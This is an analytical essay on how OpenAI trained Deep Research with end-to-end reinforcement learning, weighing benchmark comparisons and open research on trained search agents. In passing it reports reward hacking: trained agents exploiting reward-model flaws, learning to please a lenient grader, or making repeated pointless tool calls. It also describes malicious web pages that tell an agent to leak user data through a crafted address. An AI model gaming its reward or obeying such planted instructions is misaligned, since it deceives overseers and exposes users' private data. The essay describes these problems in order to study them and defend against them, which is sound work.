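# OpenAI's claim that Deep Research learned browsing through end-to-end reinforcement learning

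## What OpenAI said about how Deep Research was trained

Deep Research is an agent inside ChatGPT that searches the web and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan later that month. A user might ask for a literature review, a competitor analysis or advice on a commuter bike. Deep Research then works for 5 to 30 minutes, running searches, opening web pages and PDFs, and executing small Python programs when it needs to calculate something. It uses an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

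In its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research "using end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". OpenAI said that the model learned through this training to plan and carry out multi-step searches, backtrack, and react to information as it came in. The company traced the method to o1, its first reasoning model, and credited the training with record scores on public benchmarks.

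OpenAI said that its model had learned a search strategy through practice. Developers who built web-searching systems in early 2025 commonly wrote the strategy themselves, in code.

### One question, two kinds of system

Zhiqing (Edward) Sun, who led the research with Isa Fulford, showed a sample training question in a talk that OpenAI (2025) posted on 28 March. The task is to find the title of a paper that appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. The first two authors were at Google Research, the third was at New York University, and the last was at both Google Research and Brown University. The answer is *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*.

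A language model needs tools to look anything up. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search engine, a page reader or a Python interpreter. The scaffold is the code and prompts around the model that supply those tools, manage the text the model sees, and sometimes set the steps it follows. A scaffold is a workflow when human-written code fixes the order of the steps and the model only carries them out.

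Suppose a programmer has written a workflow with four steps: split, search, summarise, write. The model first splits the question into separate queries, perhaps one for EMNLP papers from Google Research and one for researchers at Brown. The code sends each query to a search engine and collects the top ten pages. The model summarises each page, then writes an answer from the summaries. For this question, the searches would probably return the conference's home page, a list of Google publications and some staff profiles. Few web pages list authors' affiliations in a form that a search engine can match, so the right paper may be in none of the summaries. The code goes on to the writing step anyway, because it has no branch for this case. The programmer can add one, and then another for authors who have since changed jobs, but other cases will need branches too.

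An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. With the same question and the same search engine, it might start from the rarest clue, a person with posts at both Brown and Google Research. One search produces a name and a second produces that person's publications. The first EMNLP paper on the list has a third author from the wrong university, so the model goes back to the list and tries the next. It could also take the longer route Sun described, which is to gather all the papers from those years, extract the author names with a program, and look up where each author worked at the time. Nobody has to specify either route beforehand. A scaffold of code must still run the loop and execute the calls, but it no longer sets the order of work.

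### How end-to-end reinforcement learning works

Putting a model in a loop with tools does not make it good at research. A developer can add advice to the prompt, but then, as Sun put it, "we just hope that the model can follow these instructions". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example searches, usually produced by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, its attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

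The full record of one attempt is a trajectory:

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ)

Here x is the question. Each a is a stretch of text that the model generates, containing some reasoning and usually a tool call, and each o is what the tool returns, for example a page of search results. The last action, aₙ, is the final answer. A reward R(τ) scores the attempt as a whole; in the simplest case it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, the aim of training is to maximise

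J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where the average runs over the training questions and over the trajectories that the model itself produces with weights θ. This is the sense of "end-to-end": the score covers everything from the first search to the final answer, and the training adjusts one model for the whole of it. The alternative would be to tune a query writer, a page ranker and a summariser separately and then connect them.

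The web pages need some care, because they make up much of the text in a trajectory and the model did not write them. Let hₜ be everything in front of the model before step t. The probability of a trajectory is then a product of two kinds of factor:

p(τ | x; θ) = p(a₁ | h₁; θ) · q(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂; θ) · q(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · … · p(aₙ | hₙ; θ)

The p factors belong to the model. The q factors describe how search engines, websites and the Python interpreter respond, and they do not depend on θ. They therefore drop out when one asks how a change in the weights would change the expected reward:

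∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ; θ) ]

Web pages appear in this expression only as context, inside hₜ. Training changes how likely the model is to write a given thought, query or answer after reading a page, but it doesn't teach the model to reproduce the page. This is the textbook version of the method, and OpenAI has not said which variant it used.

As an invented example of how the formula works, suppose the model attempts the EMNLP question eight times and finds the right title twice. A common refinement is to subtract the average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's reward. The two successes then count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25, and the update makes every action in the successes more likely and every action in the failures less likely. A pointless search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the search that found the paper. But pointless searches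 also occur in failures, so over thousands of attempts the effects roughly cancel. A habit like checking affiliations before answering is more common in successes, so it becomes stronger.

In the OpenAI talk, Fulford explained why the team applied end-to-end reinforcement learning to browsing. About a year earlier, the company had been training reasoning models mostly on mathematics, science and coding, and the team did not want to rely on those skills carrying over to everyday research. Fulford thought a robust agent needs end-to-end training on the kinds of task it will be used for.

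### The training tasks and the grader

OpenAI's most specific written account of the training is three paragraphs in its *Deep Research System Card*, a safety document dated 25 February 2025. The company says it built new browsing datasets for research uses and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. It says the model learned basic browsing operations (searching, clicking, scrolling and interpreting files), how to use Python in a sealed environment, and the reasoning needed to find a particular fact or write a long report from many websites.

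Sun said in the talk that the model used a simplified browser. The developers had defined its actions in advance (issue a query, click a link, scroll), so the model learned when to use them. It alternated between reasoning and tool calls, so each result could affect the next call.

The tasks ranged from questions with known answers, which a computer can mark, to open-ended requests that came with a rubric, or list of grading criteria. For a report on treatments for a disease, the criteria might include naming every approved therapy and citing a trial for each. OpenAI used a reasoning model to grade both kinds of task. It also trained Deep Research on safety data reused from o1 and on new safety examples specific to browsing, some of them meant to make the model ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

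The grader matters more for reports than for tasks like the EMNLP question, where it only has to check a title. The reward for a report depends on the grader's assessment of its quality, so if the grader favours long or confident answers, the model will learn to write them. OpenAI has not published any check of the training grader against human experts. At launch, OpenAI said the product was poor at conveying uncertainty and sometimes failed to distinguish authoritative sources from rumours, but it did not attribute either fault to the grading.

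### The case against hand-built graphs

The team argued for its approach most fully about three weeks after the launch, in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital titled *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Fulford described the model as a fine-tuned version of o3 with a browsing tool and a Python tool. One of the hosts asked whether this meant that developers no longer had to lay out a graph of decisions. "It's all driven by the model itself," Fulford replied.

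Josh Tobin, who led the product with Fulford, had built agents differently at a startup. Developers there drew a graph of operations and put language models at some of its nodes, so that a model could make local choices while a human determined the overall sequence. Tobin thought this was a good way to build a prototype, but "it falls down pretty quickly in the real world", because nobody can anticipate every situation the system will meet, and because the models had never been trained to make those particular decisions, only similar ones. Tobin's general rule was that "you get what you optimize for", and a chain of separately trained parts is not optimised for the final result.

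These two objections support different remedies. Letting an existing model control the loop may be enough to fix the problem of a fixed sequence, but a model that lacks practice needs training, whoever controls the loop. Deep Research made both changes at once and also used a different model. Tobin had returned to OpenAI about six months before the interview, around the time o1 came out, so the startup's graphs almost certainly ran on weaker models than o3. Tobin's experience is useful testimony from someone who has built both kinds of system, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Asked what made the product work, Fulford called it a combination and attributed much of the analytical ability to o3 itself.

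Fulford and Tobin both still saw uses for hand-written logic. Fulford recommended it for specific, predictable workflows. Tobin said developers should use it to enforce hard rules, such as never letting a model touch a certain database, rather than rely on training.

Both also gave the data a lot of credit. Tobin, who had joined the project late, called making high-quality datasets one of the hidden keys to its success and said that data quality probably affects a model's quality more than anything else. Fulford singled out Sun's skill at improving any dataset. In a later Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford said that reinforcement learning needs little data, so the team could curate a small, very good collection that was "minuscule" compared with the text used in pre-training. The team therefore used its judgement to choose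 the tasks and the standards for marking them, rather than to write the steps.

### What surrounded the model

OpenAI's claim is narrower than it may sound. The model started as o3, which had already been pre-trained on an enormous body of text and trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It also used tools, and the product contained a fair amount of code and several other models.

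Before starting its research, the system asked the user clarifying questions. Fulford told the OpenAI audience that these came from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and that the request then went to the fine-tuned o3. The team added this step because users rarely put enough detail into a first message and would be waiting up to half an hour for the result. A separate o3-mini model with a custom prompt summarised the chain of thought. OpenAI also put a blocklist and output filters around the system, and it did not let the model construct web addresses or navigate to arbitrary ones. This last rule guards against malicious pages that instruct the model to visit an address containing the user's private data, which would send the data to whoever owns the site. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions and also enforced the restriction in code, broadly in line with Tobin's advice on hard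 rules.

*Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes one further step in ChatGPT. After an intermediate model asks the clarifying questions, an intermediate model rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt, and then the research model starts work. The guide is undated but uses GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as its example, so the rewriting step may have been added after the product launched. Developers who call the research model directly get neither the clarifying questions nor the rewriting, and have to supply a complete prompt themselves.

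A later copy of the guide, OpenAI's *deep research*, includes sample instructions for a model that rewrites the user's request. They tell the rewriter to ask for tables where they would help, and to prefer manufacturers' sites to aggregators for products and original papers to survey articles for science. These are samples for developers, and ChatGPT doesn't necessarily use them. Still, a person wrote this research strategy, and it reaches the model through its prompt.

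This is consistent with Fulford's remark about control. The model chose the order of searches between receiving the finished prompt and delivering the report. The code determined what happened before that, which actions were available, and which were forbidden.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

Soon after the launch, the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Agents Go Deep* that OpenAI had not released detailed information about how it built Deep Research. Later talks and interviews added some details, but not enough for anyone outside the company to repeat the training.

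OpenAI has not named the algorithm. Sun said in the later Sequoia Capital interview that the same one had worked for o1, Deep Research and ChatGPT agent, a successor product from July 2025, but OpenAI has not published o1's algorithm either. It also has not disclosed how many tasks it used, what proportions had known answers and relied on rubrics, or how much computing power the training took. Sun mentioned hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, but those were for training ChatGPT agent. Deep Research had needed only browsing and Python, which Sun called mature tools.

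OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning to train Deep Research's text browsing, but it has neither mentioned nor ruled out a supervised warm start. A warm start is a round of imitation before reinforcement learning, which helps the model succeed often enough to learn: if all eight attempts at a question fail, they get the same score, and the update can't favor any of them. The term "fine-tuned" doesn't settle the question, since people use it for both kinds of training. Casey Chu, who worked on the visual browser in ChatGPT agent, said that a model must already manage basic tasks before reinforcement learning can help, and that getting there had taken two or three years, but that remark was about clicking around graphical pages.

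It is also unclear whether the model practised on the live web or on stored copies of pages. Live pages change between attempts, and a question's correct answer can change with them. Stored pages avoid this problem but leave out some of the mess the model will face in use. Fulford described the model to Sequoia Capital as "reacting to live web information", and Sun said the search tool sends queries to Google or Bing. Both remarks fit training on the live web, but they could equally describe the finished product.

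The most important omission is an ablation, a rerun of the experiment with one ingredient removed. OpenAI published two comparisons that look similar, but they vary what the finished model may do rather than how OpenAI trained it. The launch post shows that the success rate on expert tasks rose as the model made more tool calls. The system card reports tests on hacking exercises with and without browsing. With browsing, the model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts at professional-level exercises. That fell to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model found hints or solutions online, which was within the margin of error of the result without browsing.

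A relevant test of the claim would compare Deep Research with the same o3 without the browsing training, given the same tools and the same freedom to choose its steps. An early demo was a little like that second system. Fulford built it with two colleagues, Yash Patil and Thomas Dimson, to win support inside OpenAI. Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a summary of a talk by Fulford in May 2025, says they made the demo by prompting existing models, with no new training. A language model wrote that summary, and apparently one also wrote Glasp's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* (2025), which agrees on the point. If the summaries are right, prompting alone was good enough to persuade OpenAI to fund the project. OpenAI may well have measured how much the trained model improved on the demo, but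 neither summary gives a score for the demo.

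## Benchmark comparisons with hand-built agents

At launch, OpenAI credited the training with record scores on two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Both records were broken long ago, but the results are still relevant to the claim because they compare Deep Research with systems that lacked its browsing training. The comparisons are imperfect because those systems also differed from Deep Research in other ways.

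### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 3,000 expert-level questions with definite answers, on subjects from ecology to rocket science. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that it was written because language models were already scoring above 90% on older ones. Deep Research answered 26.6% of the questions correctly. In OpenAI's published table, o1 scored 9.1% and o3-mini, at its high setting, 13.0%. Fortune (2025) called the result a "nearly threefold jump" over the previous leaders.

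Deep Research could browse the web and run Python during Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's table marks no other model as having tools, and *Agents Go Deep* says that o1 had none. Testing without tools was normal for this exam, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official leaderboard excludes tool use. The o3-mini score covers only the text questions because that model could not read images.

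The jump from o1 to Deep Research therefore combines a newer model, a set of tools and the browsing training. Tools alone can make a large difference. In the OpenAI talk, Fulford described how Deep Research would look up existing work on an exam question, find the equations it needed and do the calculation. A model without a search engine has to remember the equations. OpenAI (2025) warned in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, its launch post for the finished o3, that some mathematics scores obtained with Python "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access".

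Testing Deep Research with tools was reasonable because OpenAI had trained it to use them, but the result cannot show how much of the gain came from the training.

### GAIA and the previous record

GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that take several steps of browsing, file reading and reasoning but have one short answer. One of them asks which fruits in a 2008 painting also appeared on the October 1949 breakfast menu of a certain ocean liner, which the solver must identify from a film it was later used in. The questions come in three levels of difficulty. OpenAI reported these scores, in per cent:

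| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best entry | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| Deep Research, single attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 |
| Deep Research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

The previous best entry was h2oGPTe, an agent from H2O.ai. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) lists h2oGPTe with the same score as that entry at every level. Deep Research and h2oGPTe both answered the questions in GAIA's public validation set, which has 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3 (*Agent KB*, 2025). Weighting each system's level scores by those counts reproduces its average.

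Deep Research's single-attempt lead of 3.7 points amounts to about six of the 165 questions, which is too few to establish much. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) compares a later agent, Leni, with Deep Research on the same set and finds that even a lead of nearly 8 points is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). But the published 3.7-point gap probably understates Deep Research's advantage, because h2oGPTe took a majority vote over three attempts at each question. Deep Research led by 8.9 points when it had 64 attempts, so a fair comparison would likely show a lead between those two figures.

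The design of h2oGPTe matters more for OpenAI's claim, because the system that held the old record already let the model control the loop, unlike the hand-drawn graphs that Tobin criticised. It was a single agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no fine-tuning. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, described it as having "minimal scaffolding, no orchestration", and said the model made its own decisions about which tools to use. McKinney also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom the company later listed among Deep Research's contributors, on the danger of spending six months on scaffolding that the next model makes unnecessary. Deep Research differed from h2oGPTe in its model, its tools and OpenAI's training.

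OpenAI found that GAIA's answers were widely available online, so it blocked several websites during its test. The agent could still find answers on other sites or recall any it had seen in pre-training. GAIA has a separate test set whose answers are private, but OpenAI reported no score on it. The JoyAgent team tested its own agent on both sets, and it scored 75.2% on the public questions and 67.1% on the private ones. The gap could come from leaks, from tuning the agent on the public questions, or from the private questions being harder.

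### The Hugging Face replication

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, published a replication of Deep Research on 4 February 2025. *Open-source DeepResearch*, its post about the project, describes Deep Research as a language model plus an internal "agentic framework" that guides the model's use of tools and organises its actions in steps. OpenAI had said little about any such framework, so the team gave itself 24 hours to build one and release the code. The post does not mention reinforcement learning.

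The team ran its agent on o1, as Hugging Face said when it announced the project. *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*, from the news site The Decoder, wrongly says the agent used open models, though it correctly names OpenAI's browsing-trained o3 as a key difference. The team took a simple text browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft Research agent, and changed them very little. Its main addition was the way the agent expressed its actions.

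Many agents call a tool by writing a short record in JSON, a structured text format, that names the tool and its inputs. Hugging Face had the model write Python instead. One program can call several tools, loop over the results and store an image or a number for later. Four parallel chains of five actions would take twenty JSON records but can fit in a single program. Python may also be easier for models because their training data includes a lot of code.

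The replication agent scored 55.15% on the validation set, against about 46% for Magentic-One. When the team switched the same setup to JSON actions, the average fell to 33%. This 22-point drop is nearly twice the gap between the replication and Deep Research, and it suggests that scaffolds still mattered in early 2025.

It is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI built Deep Research. The project copied what the product did but, as *Agents Go Deep* noted, left out the training. The team was right that OpenAI's model had code around it, but it also assumed that a framework organised the steps. Fulford contradicted this three weeks later, telling Sequoia Capital that the model drove the process itself. The public demo also struggled with long searches. One user posted an error message showing that the agent had tried to send the model 419,624 tokens (small pieces of text) when the limit was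 128,000.

### What is in the 12-point gap

Let A be the score that the early o3, before any browsing training, would have got in Hugging Face's scaffold. Let B be the score of that same o3 with OpenAI's tools and loop. The gap between the replication and Deep Research then splits into three parts:

67.36 − 55.15 = (A − 55.15) + (B − A) + (67.36 − B)

The first part comes from replacing o1 with o3, the second from better tools and scaffolding, and the third from the training. Nobody has published A or B.

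Princeton University's agent leaderboard gives some reason to doubt that the first part is positive, even though o3 was the stronger model. Its page *HF Open Deep Research* reports GAIA scores for Hugging Face's scaffold with 15 models, ranging from 19.39% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.80% with GPT-5. The released version of o3 scored only 32.73% at medium effort, while the smaller o4-mini scored 55.76% at high effort. This may be partly because some models work poorly with this scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at its high setting, scored 35.76% in it but 64.24% in Princeton's own scaffold, according to the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page. These are single runs, but differences that large are hard to attribute to chance.

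Deep Research probably did not benefit from the browser in Operator, an OpenAI agent that works with web pages visually, although Hugging Face suspected it did. Sun described a simplified browser, and OpenAI offered a visual browser for deep research only in July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent. But Deep Research could interpret images and PDFs, while the replication used a text browser and a reader for text files. GAIA includes questions about images, like the one about the painting, so this difference must have lowered the replication's score somewhat.

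The training could account for most of the 12 points, or for very little. If A were as low as the released o3's score, the tools and training together would account for about 35 points, but how much each contributed would still be unknown.

### Hand-built agents that later scored higher

Deep Research did not hold the GAIA record for long. Less than two months after the launch, Fulford said in the OpenAI talk that there had already been new high scores. The table below gives validation scores for several later agents whose developers built a scaffold around existing models. The NIS-Agent figures come from *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) and the rest from *JoyAgent-JDGenie*.

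| Agent | Base models | GAIA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NIS-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 67.88 |
| OWL | Claude 3.7 and others | 69.1 |
| Trase | Claude models and others | 70.30 |
| Langfun | Claude 3.7 and others | 71.52 |
| NIS-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.73 |
| MiroFlow | Claude 3.7 and others | 74.5 |
| JoyAgent | Claude 4 and o4-mini | 75.2 |

The GPT-4.1 result is the most informative because GPT-4.1 is an ordinary chat model, not a reasoning model. An agent built with Hugging Face's library scored 59.39% with the same model, so the NIS-Agent scaffold added about 8 points. But NIS-Agent's developers were working more than a year after the Deep Research launch and could learn from the public questions and many earlier designs.

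These agents show that a developer could match Deep Research on GAIA without doing any browsing training of their own. They don't show that such training was useless, because all the base models with a version number in the table came out after Deep Research, and their makers may have trained them extensively to use tools. GAIA also no longer separates the best systems. Steel.dev, a company that tracks the leaderboard, lists 2026 agents built on combinations of GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and o3 that score above 92%. McKinney put human accuracy at about 92%.

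### Deep Research and the general-purpose o3

OpenAI released o3 as a general-purpose model in April 2025. It seems to provide the missing comparison, since it belongs to the same model family as Deep Research but doesn't have that product built around it. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) lists both o3 and Deep Research in a table compiled to assess the paper's own search agent, DeepMiner. The table includes percentage scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and on a Chinese counterpart.

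| System | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 51.5 | 42.9 | 67.4 |
| o3 with tools | 49.7 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with tools | 12.2 | 29.1 | 68.3 |

On these figures o3 is about level with Deep Research on BrowseComp, slightly ahead on GAIA and well ahead in Chinese. The released o3 had also been through browsing training, so these results don't show that Deep Research's specialised training added nothing. OpenAI said in its launch post that it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools. According to Sequoia Capital's machine-written summary of the May 2025 talk, Fulford said o3 was good at searching "because it's trained with the same tools and browsing datasets" as Deep Research. The summary's wording may not be exact, but the substance fits the launch post.

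The table therefore compares two models that were both trained to browse. It suggests that OpenAI could add the skill to a general model without losing much, which is useful to know about the method, but it doesn't measure the method's effect.

Claude 4 Sonnet scores close to both OpenAI systems on GAIA but about 40 points below them on BrowseComp. One would expect this pattern if browsing practice mattered most on long, difficult searches, but it is weak evidence because Claude differs from o3 in far more than its browsing practice. Tang and colleagues also copied the baseline scores from other reports instead of running the systems themselves. *From Inertia to Objectivity* marks the same 68.3% for Claude as coming from 103 text-only GAIA questions, so the scores in the GAIA column may not all be based on the same questions.

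### The missing test

To measure the effect of the training, OpenAI would need to publish the score of the early o3 without the browsing training, using the same tools, prompt and time limit as Deep Research. BrowseComp would be a better test than GAIA, where a few more right or wrong answers can change the ranking. Running both versions in a fixed workflow as well would show whether the training helps only when the model chooses its own steps.

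Outside researchers can separate the effect of a scaffold from the effect of a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes an experiment that would do this by testing five models in each of three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions per pairing, for 6,255 runs in all. Isolating the effect of browsing training would also require a version of the model from before that training, and the o3 that OpenAI released had already been trained to browse.

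## Open experiments that trained search agents

Researchers can test an open model as a search agent, train it, and test it again in the same scaffold. This comparison is missing for Deep Research. Several groups have done it with open models since early 2025, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But OpenAI ran the first experiment of this kind more than three years before Deep Research.

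### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. GPT-3 had not learned these commands, so the team first trained it to imitate people. They had people use the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, then fine-tuned the model on the commands those people issued.

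The team then collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts such preferences. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the browsing model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model. They also tried answer selection, in which they had the imitation-trained model answer each question 64 times and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time, and preferred the selected answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the best version of WebGPT did not use reinforcement learning.

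Selection had 64 attempts at each question, so the comparison was unequal. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that reinforcement learning was more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward model. Still, WebGPT learned most of its browsing by copying people. The later experiments start from much stronger models, and many use questions with known answers, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

### One training step

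A common method in the recent work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, used it with 16 attempts per question. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts at the EMNLP question were correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, it would get +2.65, while if four were correct, each would get +1. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model.

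If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the tasks have to be hard but sometimes solvable. To find such tasks, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 256 attempts at each candidate question in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. They kept harder questions that the model solved between 2.5% and 10% of the time, and easier ones that it solved between 2.5% and 50% of the time. But a model with a 2.5% success rate will fail all eight attempts about 82% of the time, so it learns nothing from most sets of attempts at questions near the lower limit.

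### Training on the live web

DeepResearcher, released in April 2025, is one of the closest open counterparts to OpenAI's description. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 80,000 questions, three quarters of which required combining several facts. They discarded any question that the untrained model could answer from memory in any of ten tries. The agent searched the live web, and its reward depended on how many words its final answer shared with the reference answer, with a penalty for malformed output but no instructions on how to search.

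During training, the average word-overlap score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and the agent made more tool calls. These changes are better evidence than the paper's headline comparisons because they were measured in one model as it trained.

DeepResearcher reports gains of up to 28.9 points over prompt-engineered agents and up to 7.2 points over agents trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed document collection. The 28.9 points come from 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. DeepResearcher scored 66.6% there, and a prompted agent with web search scored 37.7%. But R1-Searcher, which learned from a fixed collection, scored 65.8% on the same questions, so most of the gain apparently did not come from training on the live web. The 7.2 points come from Bamboogle, where DeepResearcher scored 72.8% and R1-Searcher 65.6%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions,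 so DeepResearcher answered just nine more correctly. Some of the answers are outside Wikipedia, and live training may help with those. These results are too mixed to support the claim by Zheng and colleagues that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement".

They also reported that the trained agent made plans, revised them, and checked answers against further sources. In one case it found the right answer with its first tool call but kept searching to confirm it. They based these observations on four example trajectories and gave no count of how often the untrained model did the same things.

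When the model requested a page, a separate browsing agent read it in segments, decided when to stop, and returned the relevant parts. The reinforcement learning was end-to-end for the model that planned the search, but the browsing agent made some of the decisions about reading.

### A single agent, and the scaffold around it

*SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025), which Salesforce released in September, replaced that division of labour with a single agent. The agent has a search tool, a page reader and a Python interpreter, and it receives no instructions about the order of its steps. Like OpenAI, Salesforce started from models that already had reasoning training. Its best agent, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, slightly above Deep Research's 26.6% on the full exam.

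For two other models, the team reported scores before and after it changed the scaffold, and again after reinforcement learning. FRAMES is a test of questions that need facts from several pages. The scores are percentages:

| Model and test | Standard chat format | New scaffold | New scaffold and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 52.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
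| QwQ-32B, FRAMES | 58.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.2 |

The main change to the scaffold was to put the question and all the earlier tool results into one message and drop the earlier reasoning, because both models reasoned worse as a conversation got longer. The change helped more than the training did on FRAMES, but less on Humanity's Last Exam.

When trained with the usual advantages, the 8-billion-parameter agent made more and more tool calls, many of them identical, while its scores fell. Long attempts dominated the updates because they contain more steps. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by dividing each attempt's advantage by its number of steps. In theory, the reinforcement of pointless searches roughly cancels out over many attempts, but in practice this may require a correction like this one.

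### Rewards for long reports

Most of these agents learned from questions with short answers, whereas people mainly use Deep Research to write reports. OpenAI said it graded open-ended tasks with rubrics but did not explain how it wrote them. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to write such rubrics.

A language model first searches the web and writes a rubric of criteria for each question. During training, it compares the agent's attempts and adds criteria for good points that the rubric missed and bad habits that it did not penalise. A second model scores each report against the rubric. The system then drops any added criteria on which all the attempts scored the same, because they cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. Small extra rewards encourage correct formatting, searching and accurate citations. In one test, the agent began to insert Python code into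 a literature survey, and the system added criteria that penalised this behaviour.

DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters. Its average score on four report-writing benchmarks was 31.9 before training, 53.9 after it imitated trajectories from GPT-5, and 63.7 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9, although it was tested on only 100 questions for two of the benchmarks. The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the rubrics. In a shorter experiment, 500 steps with one general rubric lowered the average by 1.1 points, while criteria based on an initial search raised it by 1.7.

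The same benchmark results include a fixed workflow of the kind Tobin criticised, Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs on Claude Sonnet and specialises in scientific literature. It scored 87.7 on a test of literature questions, just ahead of DR Tulu's 86.8, but 32.0 on health questions, where DR Tulu scored 50.2. The underlying models differ, but the results fit Tobin's and Fulford's view that hand-written steps work well for predictable tasks and poorly for others.

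### How far imitation alone can go

These experiments don't show that an agent needs reinforcement learning to learn search. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning. A teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempted about 6,000 questions many times each, using a fixed collection of 15 million documents. The team kept around 55,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers and trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Nano, to imitate them. Training took about eight hours on eight processors. The trained model scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, compared with 20.8% for Nemotron-3-Nano without this training. This may not be a strict before-and-after comparison, because the team fine-tuned the base checkpoint and the 20.8% may belong to the finished release.

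The student also improved on the live web, scoring 26.3% on BrowseComp against 10.6% for Nemotron-3-Nano. A model therefore doesn't always need to train on the live web to search it. More surprisingly, training only on trajectories that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, at 55.06%. The student was apparently learning the teacher's search methods, which were competent even when the teacher's answer was wrong.

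The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, comes from OpenAI, which very probably trained it with reinforcement learning, as it did o1 and o3. Nguyen and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-OSS model made up to ten times as many tool calls as the Qwen-family models they trained. If reinforcement learning did shape the teacher's searching, then Li and colleagues showed that imitation can transfer the skill with little compute, but they did not show that the skill can arise without reinforcement learning. The student also scored lower than its teacher, which reached 62.17% with the same tools.

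The same doubt applies to *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which argues that online reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes fresh searches throughout training, is "not all you need". Its 8-billion-parameter agent first imitated 33,000 trajectories from unnamed proprietary models. The agent then made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and direct preference optimisation trained the agent to favour the better ones. This second stage does learn from scores on the agent's own attempts, but the batch of attempts is fixed.

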